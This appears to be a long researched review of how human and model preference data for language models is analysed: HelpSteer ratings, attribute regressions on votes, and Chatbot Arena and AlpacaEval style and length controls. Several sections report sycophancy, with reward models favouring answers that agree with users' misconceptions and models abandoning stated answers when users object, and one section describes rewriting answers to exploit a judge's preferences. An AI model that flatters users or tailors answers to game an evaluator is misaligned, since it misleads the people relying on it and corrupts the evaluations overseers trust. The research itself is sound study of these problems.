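The annotators had also compared the two answers directly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these comparisons a few months later in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. After rating both answers, each annotator chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". There was no option for a tie, but annotators could use a seventh option to mark both answers as invalid.

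The preferences mostly follow the ratings. The difference in helpfulness between the two answers correlates at 0.90 with the preference, so it explains about 81% of the variance. In 93.4% of the strong preferences, the helpfulness ratings differed by three or four points. The people choosing had just rated both answers and would naturally want to be consistent, which makes this agreement less impressive.

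When two answers had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their view that comparisons capture differences too fine for a five-point scale.

Part of that figure probably comes from chance. The researchers kept the three closest votes on each pair, removed pairs where those votes were more than two steps apart, and rounded the average, so a pair shows a preference only if all three remaining votes favour the same answer. Three people choosing by coin flip would all favour the same answer 25% of the time. With five annotators, at least three must favour the same answer, so if everyone rates one answer or the other "slightly better", the pair always shows a preference. HelpSteer2's average of 3.41 raters per answer implies that about a fifth of answers had five raters. Guessing alone could therefore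 produce a preference in up to about 40% of pairs.

The guidelines' instruction to prefer the shorter answer when everything else was equal could account for some of the rest. Under that rule, all the annotators can find two answers equally helpful and still prefer the same one.

The guidelines also ranked instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and annotators were to favor the higher-ranked criterion in any trade-off. A weighted sum can reproduce such a ranking if each weight is large enough relative to the ones below it. With scores from 0 to 4, weights of 125, 25, 5 and 1 would work, since one extra point for instruction following adds 125 to the total and the other three criteria can contribute at most 124. Additive weights fitted to these preferences would partly measure how closely annotators followed the ranking, which may not match what ordinary users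 want.

### One rating or five?

If the helpfulness rating is already an overall judgment, training a reward model on the other four ratings may be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues tested this by training two versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one to predict only helpfulness and one to predict all five ratings.

| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
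| Helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| All five ratings | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |

A gap of 0.6 points is too small to show that either version is better. At about 93% accuracy on 2,985 prompts, each overall score has a standard error of roughly 0.5 points. Both models were tested on the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise, but if they disagreed on 5% of them, the standard error of the gap would still be about 0.4. Training adds uncertainty too. In another experiment, the researchers removed 42 prompts that resembled RewardBench prompts, about 0.4% of the data, and their retrained model's score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The five-rating model was also ahead on Chat-Hard, the category that requires telling great answers from good ones.

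The researchers chose the five-rating model's weights on RewardBench itself, trying every combination of values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. None of the roughly four million combinations reached 93.0, including the one that puts all the weight on helpfulness. The model's lower score must therefore have come from training, where learning five targets may have made the helpfulness prediction slightly worse, or from luck.

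This also explains why the result doesn't contradict the 1.0-point loss from using helpfulness alone in the 340B model. There, the researchers reweighted the ratings of a model that had already learned all five, and they tuned the weights on the test. Both experiments include helpfulness as an input, so neither shows whether the other four attributes can replace the overall verdict.

Direct preferences may add information that the ratings lack. Further training on them raised the helpfulness-only model's score from 93.0 to 93.7, while further training on pairs made from the ratings lowered it slightly to 92.9. The gap is again small, and the researchers used the same benchmark to pick the best version of each model.

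Later researchers still use attributes. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a model that learns overall preferences and attribute ratings together, on the assumption that the preference score and the combined attribute scores rise together.

### The reasons annotators gave

HelpSteer2-Preference also asked annotators to explain each choice in writing. Wang and colleagues took one explanation for each of 6,618 pairs and used a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, to identify which qualities each explanation discussed. Helpfulness came up in 77.5% of explanations, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%.

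The researchers then checked the explanations for 24 more factors from earlier research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Factors close to the HelpSteer ratings appeared in 90.1% of explanations, stylistic factors in 5.9% and sycophantic ones in 1.4%. The researchers attribute this to their guidance, which told annotators to focus on substance.

The 5.9% depends heavily on what counts as style. It covers qualities such as friendly, funny, persuasive and authoritative, but not "well written" (38.0%), "concise" (19.7%) or "structured" (13.5%), which are in the HelpSteer group. Many people would call all three style, and counting them that way would raise the stylistic share to at least 38%.

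More fundamentally, these explanations may not identify what caused the annotators' preferences. Annotators who know that they should judge substance will give reasons of substance, whether or not those reasons decided their choice, and they may not know what swayed them. Only 0.3% of explanations mentioned an authoritative tone, but Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. An annotator who missed such errors would sincerely write that the confident answer was more accurate.

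How often annotators mention a quality is also a poor measure of its weight. They have no reason to mention coherence when both answers are coherent, as most answers were in HelpSteer2.

One way to test the explanations is to see whether they help predict the choices. Wang and colleagues trained some models to write an explanation before naming the better answer, and these scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for models trained only to name the better answer. This is only weak evidence against the explanations, because writing them is a harder task and the dataset was small.

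### What HelpSteer3 kept and dropped

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) dropped the five ratings but kept the seven options, the three to five annotators per pair and the written explanations, now one or two sentences long. The dataset is much larger, with 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. It also adds science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science and work experience for programming.

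The researchers also stopped using RewardBench because the best models had scored above 95% and some prompts revealed which answer was preferred. In the mathematics questions, for example, only the preferred answers put the result in a box. They moved to newer tests, including RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in short, long and heavily formatted versions.

RM-Bench gives a better check on the annotators' stated reasons, because it shows what a model learned from their choices. The annotation guidelines built on those of HelpSteer2-Preference, which penalized unnecessary length, yet the reward model trained on the English-language pairs favoured longer answers. It scored a short correct answer above a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when the incorrect answer was long. For the model trained on the other languages, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.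 The English-language annotators may have favoured length without saying so. Alternatively, the longer answers in their data may usually have been better, and the model may have learned to rely on length even though the annotators did not.

Annotation instructions can also create a preference for style. HelpSteer3's programming annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked. A reward model trained only on their choices was right 94.0% of the time on RM-Bench when the correct answer was longer or more formatted. When the incorrect answer was longer or more formatted, accuracy fell to 52.2%, close to guessing.

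Five fixed attributes can't cover everything that people want. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) tests which answer best suits a particular user, and reports that a reward model's estimates of the five HelpSteer ratings had little correlation with the personalized choices. NVIDIA itself replaced the ratings with written feedback. For a companion dataset, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected this feedback on answers, along with edits based on it, and trained models to produce both. Written feedback can mention any quality, but it doesn't come with scores, so anyone who wants to fit an additive model to HelpSteer3's preferences first has to measure the attributes some other way.

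## Regressing votes on lists of named properties

When a dataset has votes but no attribute scores, researchers can have a language model score every answer on a list of attributes, then fit weights that predict the votes from those scores. The main studies of this kind, from 2023 and 2024, used GPT-4 to score the answers. Newer models have since replaced the ones that wrote those answers.

### Summaries as bundles of factors

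*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) studied human judgments of summaries that OpenAI had released. It used 5,000 votes on summaries of Reddit posts, plus another 2,058 Reddit pairs and 1,254 news pairs built from ratings. GPT-4 checked each summary for clarity, invented facts and similar properties, and programs sorted the summaries into four groups by length. Each resulting label, such as "no invented facts" or "longest quarter", is a factor.

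The researchers compared the factors using a Bradley–Terry model. When one summary wins a vote, each of its factors counts as beating each of the loser's factors, excluding any they share. In one example, the first summary has seven unshared factors and the second has eight, so a single vote produces 56 wins.

The strengths of all the factors add up to 1. In the 5,000 Reddit votes, serving the same purpose as the original post had the highest strength, 0.074, and containing many invented facts had the lowest, 0.007. Having no invented facts ranked only seventh. Being among the longest summaries ranked first for news but eighth in the Reddit votes.

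These strengths are not regression weights, because the method doesn't hold the other factors fixed. Suppose voters care only about how much of the source a summary covers. Long summaries usually cover more, so length also wins most of its comparisons and gets a high strength. A regression would compare long and short summaries with equal coverage and give length no weight. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is strong. As a check, they added random factors, which ranked in the middle. This suggests that noise alone doesn't make a factor rank high, but a factor that merely accompanies a real cause still would. They also suspect three-way interactions between factors but did not test for them.

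### Matching the user's beliefs

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses a regression to test whether people's votes reward an assistant for agreeing with the user. The data are 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. Claude 2 generated possible attributes, and the researchers merged similar ones into a list of 24. (The main text counts 23, perhaps because it reports two of them together.) For each attribute, GPT-4 labeled which response had more of it, or labeled the two as similar.

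The fitted model predicted 71.3% of 1,000 held-out votes. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data had reached about 72% in earlier work. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so the gap is within sampling error.

This is a good result for the additive model, since the larger model reads the full text and could learn interactions between properties. But GPT-4 also read the full text, and some of the questions it answered, such as which response is "better written" or more relevant to the query, are close to asking which response is better overall. GPT-4 may have combined several qualities in answering them. Inconsistency in people's votes may also have kept both models from doing much better.

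No single attribute changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A response that is ahead on the strongest attribute and level on the rest wins 56% of the time, an odds ratio of about 1.27. A response ahead on five attributes of that strength would win about 77% of the time.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the attributes that most raised a response's chance of being preferred. GPT-4 had judged agreement with stated beliefs and with implied beliefs separately, but the two estimates were too correlated to be reliable on their own, so Sharma and colleagues reported their combined effect. They refitted the model on six subsets of the data, and again leaving out one attribute at a time. Matching beliefs remained among the strongest attributes in every refit, although an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger effect. Truthfulness also made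 a response more likely to be preferred.

A separate experiment tested agreement more directly, using 266 misconceptions. For each one, people wrote a bare correction, and a language model generated two longer responses, one that explained the error and one that agreed persuasively with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above the bare correction 95% of the time. Explained corrections usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The mistaken beliefs were not their own and they had no internet access, so the times they chose the agreeing response show that they were persuaded, not that they enjoyed being agreed with.

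### Twenty-nine attributes of Arena answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, applied the same kind of regression to votes by ordinary users and compared those votes with the judgments of 32 language models. The votes came from LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*, a set of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from April to June 2023. After dropping ties and multi-turn conversations, the researchers drew 5,240 pairs: 400 with unsafe prompts, 400 from each of eight other scenarios such as code and creative writing, and 820 from each of the two largest scenarios.

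GPT-4-Turbo scored most of the 29 attributes, which fall into three groups:

- Twenty-one are basic qualities, such as "friendly", "clear" and "admit limits". GPT-4-Turbo rated both answers from 0 to 3, mostly without seeing the prompt, and a program counted words to measure length.
- Five apply only to certain prompts. An answer can support the user's stance, for example, only if the user has expressed one, which happened in 388 pairs.
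- Three count minor, moderate and severe errors. GPT-4-Turbo wrote its own reference answer to help find them.

Four of the researchers checked 50 pairs and agreed with 93.1% of the basic ratings and 85.1% of the errors.

For each attribute $i$, the researchers set $\phi_i$ to +1 if answer A scored higher, −1 if answer B did and 0 if they were level. For errors, the answer with fewer counts as the higher. The model is

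$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{29} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big), \qquad \alpha_i \sim \text{Laplace}(0,\ 0.1)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$. If A is ahead on that attribute alone, the sum is just $\alpha_i$, so A wins with probability $\sigma(\alpha_i)$. Li and colleagues call this the degree of preference. A value of 50% means that the attribute makes no difference, and a lower value means that it costs votes.

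The Laplace distribution is a prior, a statement of which weights are plausible before anyone looks at the votes. It has a sharp peak at zero and treats positive and negative weights alike. Its effect is much like that of the Lasso penalty in Hosking and colleagues' study. If one attribute is considered alone, separates the answers in $m$ pairs and wins a share $q$ of them, with $q$ above one half, its most probable degree of preference is

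$$\max\left(q - \frac{1}{0.1\,m},\ 0.5\right)$$

An attribute that wins 65% of 300 pairs therefore gets about 62%. With the same success rate in 100 pairs it gets 55%, and in 50 pairs it gets 50%, as if nobody cared. Li and colleagues used the average of the plausible weights instead of the most probable one, which softens the cutoff but pulls in the same direction. (Sharma and colleagues used a scale of 0.01, which pulls ten times as hard, but they had far more pairs.)

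### What the coding discards

Comparing the scores keeps only the direction of each difference. A rating of 3 against 0 counts the same as 3 against 2, and five errors against none counts the same as five against four. The exceptions are length, which counts only if the shorter answer has fewer than 70% of the longer one's words, and relevance, which counts only if one answer scores 0 and the other does not.

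In one published example, a user asked for a one-day Paris itinerary with no museums and preferably vegan meals. The preferred answer had one moderate error and the other had four, and the model codes this difference as just +1. GPT-4-Turbo rated the two answers 3 and 1 for relevance, but the model codes this large difference as 0.

The coding doesn't assume that the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 2 to 3, and it keeps one extreme score from dominating the fit. But this model would get some votes wrong even if people judged exactly by a weighted sum of the ratings, so its mistakes are not evidence of interactions.

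It also means that the model doesn't score individual answers. Suppose three attributes have equal weight and three answers have the ratings (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2). The first answer beats the second on two attributes, and in the same way the second beats the third and the third beats the first. A Bradley–Terry model of the answers, which gives each answer a single score, can't produce this cycle.

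### Are people less sensitive to errors?

The table shows the degree of preference for fewer errors, averaged over the scenarios. The last column shows the highest figure among the other 31 language models for each row.

| Attribute | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 62.86% | 76.19% | 65.27% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.45% | 58.00% | 55.67% |
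| Fewer minor errors | 49.01% | 50.11% | 50.54% |

Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced models. Being free of severe errors raises the odds that a response is preferred by a factor of about 1.7 for people and 3.2 for GPT-4-Turbo.

However, GPT-4-Turbo also decided what counted as an error, so when it voted against an answer with a severe error, it was partly agreeing with itself. People who disagreed about the error or didn't notice it would pull the human figure toward 50%. The other models did not have this advantage, and the highest of them is only 2.4 points above people. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-4-Turbo is unusual than that people are careless.

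The human votes are also pooled from thousands of visitors, so if some like a quality and others dislike it, its fitted weight will be close to zero. Each language model is a single judge, presumably with more consistent judgments. This may be one reason why GPT-4-Turbo's degrees of preference are generally further from 50%.

### Admitting limits and supporting the user's stance

Admitting limits was among voters' three least preferred attributes in nine of the eleven scenarios, counting unsafe prompts as a scenario. The definition covers both admitting a mistake and saying that the assistant cannot do something. When an assistant says it cannot browse the internet, it usually also fails to deliver what the user wanted. Voters may be penalizing the missing help rather than the admission, and the regression can separate the two only to the extent that its other attributes capture how much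 the answer helped.

Later work on refusals supports this reading. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) classified the answers in almost 50,000 Arena comparisons. Normal answers won 36% of the time (below 50% because of ties), refusals for technical reasons 16% and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. The gap between the two kinds of refusal suggests that voters respond to the stated reason as well as the lack of an answer. The penalty was smaller when the prompt was highly sensitive or the refusal was detailed and specific. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues) had 480 people evaluate responses to potentially harmful requests. Giving general information without actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

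In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), language models used as judges rated ethical refusals more favourably than users did, but there was no such gap for technical refusals. The difference may be narrowing. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which finds attributes without a preset list, reports a gap of about four percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a closer match to people for the other models it tested.

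In the 388 pairs where the user had expressed a stance, human voters most preferred answers that supported it. GPT-4-Turbo most preferred answers without severe errors, and supporting the user's stance was not among its top three attributes. In the 401 pairs where the prompt contained a mistake or a bias, GPT-4-Turbo most preferred answers that corrected it, while correction was not among the human voters' top three. Li and colleagues describe the human pattern as sycophancy.

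That word fits some of the cases better than others. In the Paris example, GPT-4-Turbo listed two "stances", a preference for a day without museums and a preference for vegan meals. An answer that supports these follows the user's instructions, and a voter who rewards it isn't asking for flattery. Because the attribute mixes such requests with opinions that an honest assistant might dispute, its high rank doesn't show how much people want to be agreed with. A language model also made these judgments in Sharma and colleagues' study. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise the field for not evaluating how people themselves perceive sycophancy.

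Voters' tastes also do not fully explain why models are sycophantic. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from successive stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every later checkpoint, including those from supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers before it is trained on preferences.

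### How the leading attributes change with the scenario

Li and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights to each scenario. The table lists, in order, the three attributes voters most preferred in six of those scenarios.

| Scenario | People's top three |
|---|---|
| Advice | Rich information, length, good formatting |
| Chitchat and value judgments | Length, friendliness, fewer severe errors |
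| Creative writing | Novelty, fewer severe errors, meeting the user's constraints |
| Exam questions | Fewer severe errors, step-by-step solution, authoritative tone |
| Code | Novelty, rich information, length |
| Unsafe prompts | Fewer severe errors, relevance, meeting the user's constraints |

Freedom from severe errors was among GPT-4-Turbo's top three properties in all eleven scenarios and among people's top three in eight. The three exceptions were advice, code, and functional writing such as emails and product descriptions. The result for code is surprising, since code that doesn't work is of little use, but perhaps voters did not run the code.

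Small differences in rank are probably unreliable. If an attribute separates the answers in 200 pairs, its degree of preference has a standard error of about 3.5 points before the prior shrinks it, and many attributes lie within a few points of each other.

Fitting the scenarios separately lets an attribute's weight change with the type of prompt, which is one kind of interaction. Within a scenario, the model still adds up the attributes' separate effects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes every attribute influences the verdict independently and may miss "complex interactions". Their data could hardly have supported anything else, because 29 attributes would need 406 pairwise product terms and most scenarios have fewer votes than that.

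Li and colleagues report that the fitted models reach about 80% accuracy for most judges. In their appendix, the figures are 78.12% for people, averaged over the scenarios, and 86.79% for GPT-4-Turbo. They don't say whether they measured accuracy on held-out votes. A typical scenario has 29 weights and 400 votes, so accuracy on the votes used for fitting could easily be a few points too high. The human figure therefore isn't directly comparable with Sharma and colleagues' 71.3%.

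The weights of different language models were often similar. A base model's weights had an average correlation of 0.84 to 0.96 with those of its fine-tuned versions. The one exception was LLaMA-2-7B, where the correlation was 0.52 and the regression predicted only 63% of the model's verdicts. Fine-tuning made the models' choices between answers much more decisive but seems to have had little effect on how they weighted the properties.

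### Rewriting answers to suit the judge

Because a regression on existing answers can't establish that an attribute causes votes, Li and colleagues also instructed four models to write new answers. Each answer was meant to show either the three attributes that a given judge most preferred in the prompt's scenario or the three it least preferred. The judge then compared each new answer with a reference answer by GPT-4-Turbo. The two language-model judges judged answers to 805 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test, and the human judges, two of the researchers, judged answers to 80.

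The table gives the change in each model's win rate, in percentage points, compared with its answers without the instruction.

| Model answering | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging: top three | Bottom three | GPT-4-Turbo judging: top three | Bottom three | People judging: top three | Bottom three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | +12.9 | −3.2 | −0.6 | −5.1 | +3.8 | −2.5 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | +14.5 | −2.0 | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
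| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +28.8 | −0.7 | +2.8 | −3.1 | +1.3 | −20.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | +31.9 | +2.0 | +0.8 | −27.9 | 0.0 | −15.0 |
| Average | +22.0 | −1.0 | +0.9 | −9.1 | +1.3 | −10.6 |

Answers were easy to make more appealing to GPT-3.5-Turbo, but not to GPT-4-Turbo or the human judges. Li and colleagues say that the manipulation still works on people, though less strongly, but that holds only for making answers worse. Across the four models, the top-three instruction gained the equivalent of four extra wins in 320 human comparisons, which could easily be chance, while the bottom-three instruction lost 34.

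The difference may arise because good models already try to avoid severe errors and meet the user's constraints, so telling them to do so changes little. The bottom three attributes for people usually included admitting limits, and a model told to do that may stop answering the question. The experiment changed three attributes at a time, and probably others along with them, so it cannot confirm the weight of any one attribute. Two researchers who knew the hypothesis are also a poor substitute for Arena's voters.

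Li and colleagues also used the regressions fitted to the two GPT judges, in place of the judges themselves, to label pairs of answers. They discarded the close calls and trained small Alpaca models on the rest. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 6.5% to 17.3% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, and from 3.1% to 4.1% with GPT-4-Turbo. They did not try this with the regression fitted to human votes.

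## How leaderboards separate style from substance

Li, Sharma and their colleagues fitted weights to explain votes, whereas public leaderboards fit similar regressions to remove the influence of some attributes from the ranking. If voters favour long, heavily formatted answers, a developer can raise a model's rank by making it write that way. Leaderboards try to counter this by estimating how much length and formatting contribute to a win, then ranking the models as if their answers did not differ in either.

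### Style terms in the ranking regression

The research group that started Chatbot Arena introduced a correction of this kind, style control, in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) presents it as an extension of the Bradley–Terry ranking:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the scores of the two language models. Each $z$ is a difference between their answers in one style feature, and each $\gamma$ is that feature's weight. The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. A program counts all four, so a rater's overall impression can't affect them.

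The regression estimates the model scores $\beta$ and the style weights together, and the leaderboard ranks the models by $\beta$ alone. The regression is additive, and it uses the identity of the language model as a proxy for every attribute that nobody scored.

For a feature with counts $f_A$ and $f_B$ in the two answers, the difference is

$$z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

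Dividing the difference in length between two answers by their combined length makes the difference relative. A 20-token difference gives about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (20/1,020), but about 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens (20/60). Doubling the length always gives about 0.33. The formula is cruder for formatting, because one header against none and ten headers against none both give 1, the highest possible value.

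LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with the formatting features alone and with length alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor, with a weight of 0.249. The effect of that weight on votes depends on its unit, which is unclear because the post does not define "normalize". The word usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If so, an answer one standard deviation ahead on length wins 56% of otherwise even contests, an advantage of about 43 points on the leaderboard. If the weight instead applies to the plain ratio, an answer twice as long as its rival wins only 52%, and even a much longer one could not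 exceed 56%. The first reading fits better with LMSYS's remark that coefficients need proper normalizing before they are compared, but it is still an inference.

The weight on lists is 0.111 when the regression has no term for length and 0.031 when it has one. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the larger weight included some of the effect of length. The weight on length barely changes when the formatting terms are added, but it could similarly include the effect of an attribute that nobody measured, such as useful information.

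### Which models moved

Five models that tied for sixth place before the correction ranged from fourth to eighteenth after it. The table shows their overall ranks before and after the correction, along with those of Claude 3 Opus, which rose from sixteenth.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
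| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts. Ranks can exaggerate the effect of the correction because neighbouring models often have such close scores that a small change moves a model several places.

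Correcting for formatting moved some of these models further than correcting for length did, even though the formatting weights are smaller. A model's correction depends on both the weight and how much its answers differ from its opponents', so a model whose answers are average in length but have very little formatting can gain more from the formatting terms. The weights in the formatting-only version also include some of the effect of length.

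### Adding tone and emojis

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the chatbot's side of each conversation with one of five tones, from very negative (angry or sarcastic, for example) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic). They also fitted a version without length and formatting.

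| Feature | Weight with all features | Weight with tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

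Length again has by far the largest weight, at 0.2381. If the unit is one standard deviation, a length advantage of that size also raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 56%. Emojis make almost no difference once the regression includes tone.

Every conversation has exactly one tone, so the tone weights only compare tones with each other. The negative weight for a neutral tone means that neutral answers did worse than cheerful ones, not that voters dislike neutrality in itself. The gap between neutral and very positive tones also shrinks when the regression includes length and formatting, presumably because cheerful answers tend to be longer and more heavily formatted.

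Chen and colleagues also report win rates that are not corrected for which models wrote the answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers lost to positive ones, but they beat neutral answers 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. The researchers suspect this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for a harsh answer. If so, the effect of tone depends on the prompt, and the near-zero weight on a very negative tone is an average over users who wanted harshness and users who did not.

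The new terms lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and noticeably raised Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The votes were the same, but the 2025 method counted votes won through cheerfulness as style, whereas the 2024 method had counted them toward substance.

"Substance" in these rankings is therefore everything the style terms don't measure. It includes accuracy and usefulness, but also humour, tact and willingness to agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues found that matching a user's beliefs helps a response win votes, and neither version has a term for that. A model therefore still gets credit for most of the votes it wins through flattery, unless the flattery also makes its answers longer or more cheerful.

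### What Arena does now

As of October 28, 2026, the default version of Arena's text ranking controls for style, according to the page *Chatbot Arena* on the tracking site LLM Reference. Arena still publishes the ranking without style control, and offers both versions for text, vision, search and document tasks.

The standard style features still seem to be the original ones. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations from 2025, lists token and Markdown counts as the data for style control, but not tone labels. (Markdown is the simple code that produces headers, bold text and lists.) It also reports that the style weights had been fairly stable over time, but shows them only in charts, so the April 2025 weights appear to be the latest given as numbers. Outsiders can estimate newer weights from released votes, because LMArena's *Arena-Rank*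 made the ranking code public, including the style extension.

Weights can be stable over time and still differ between kinds of task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the team noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects in search than in chat. It made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the difference.

Arena has since used the same technique for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from one-to-one chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if models from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

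Position is ideal to control for, because being on the left can't make an answer better. The case for the company term is less clear. LMArena found that Gemini models did better in continued conversations when the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model. If models write better follow-ups to answers like their own, the company term removes a real difference in quality, though that difference depends on which model wrote the preceding answer.

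### Length control for an LLM judge

LMSYS had a precedent in AlpacaEval, the public test whose 805 instructions Li, Zhou and colleagues used as prompts. Its judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability with which the judge prefers its answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if the two models' answers had the same length. They predict the judge's preference for model $m$ over baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ with

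$$q = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first two terms are the models' general strengths. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. Because tanh flattens at −1 and 1, each additional stretch of text matters less than the one before. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values let that difficulty affect models differently.

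After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over the instructions. Each model has its own slope $\phi_m$, whereas Arena uses one length weight for all models.

LMSYS calls length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues treat it as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the verdict. Setting the difference in length to zero is meant to leave only the model's direct effect on the verdict.

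Response length is better described as a mediator, since it is part of a model's behaviour. But the estimate is right only if length has no unmeasured confounders, and completeness is very probably one.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by varying the length of answers. They told models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows each win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers, in percent, before and after the correction.

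| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

One sentence of instruction moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points without the correction and by about 10 points with it. Across the models tested, the correction reduced the spread between the three versions, relative to the win rate, from 25% to 10%.

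Using instructions to change answer length gives better evidence than a regression on existing answers, although the instructions may have changed content too. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still lost about eight points after the correction. Either the correction was too weak or the concise answers left out something useful, and the win rates alone can't show which.

Length control also brought the AlpacaEval ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). Arena did not correct its ranking for style at the time, and its voters also favoured longer answers. The closer match therefore suggests that the GPT-4 judge had rewarded length more than people did, but not that length should be ignored.

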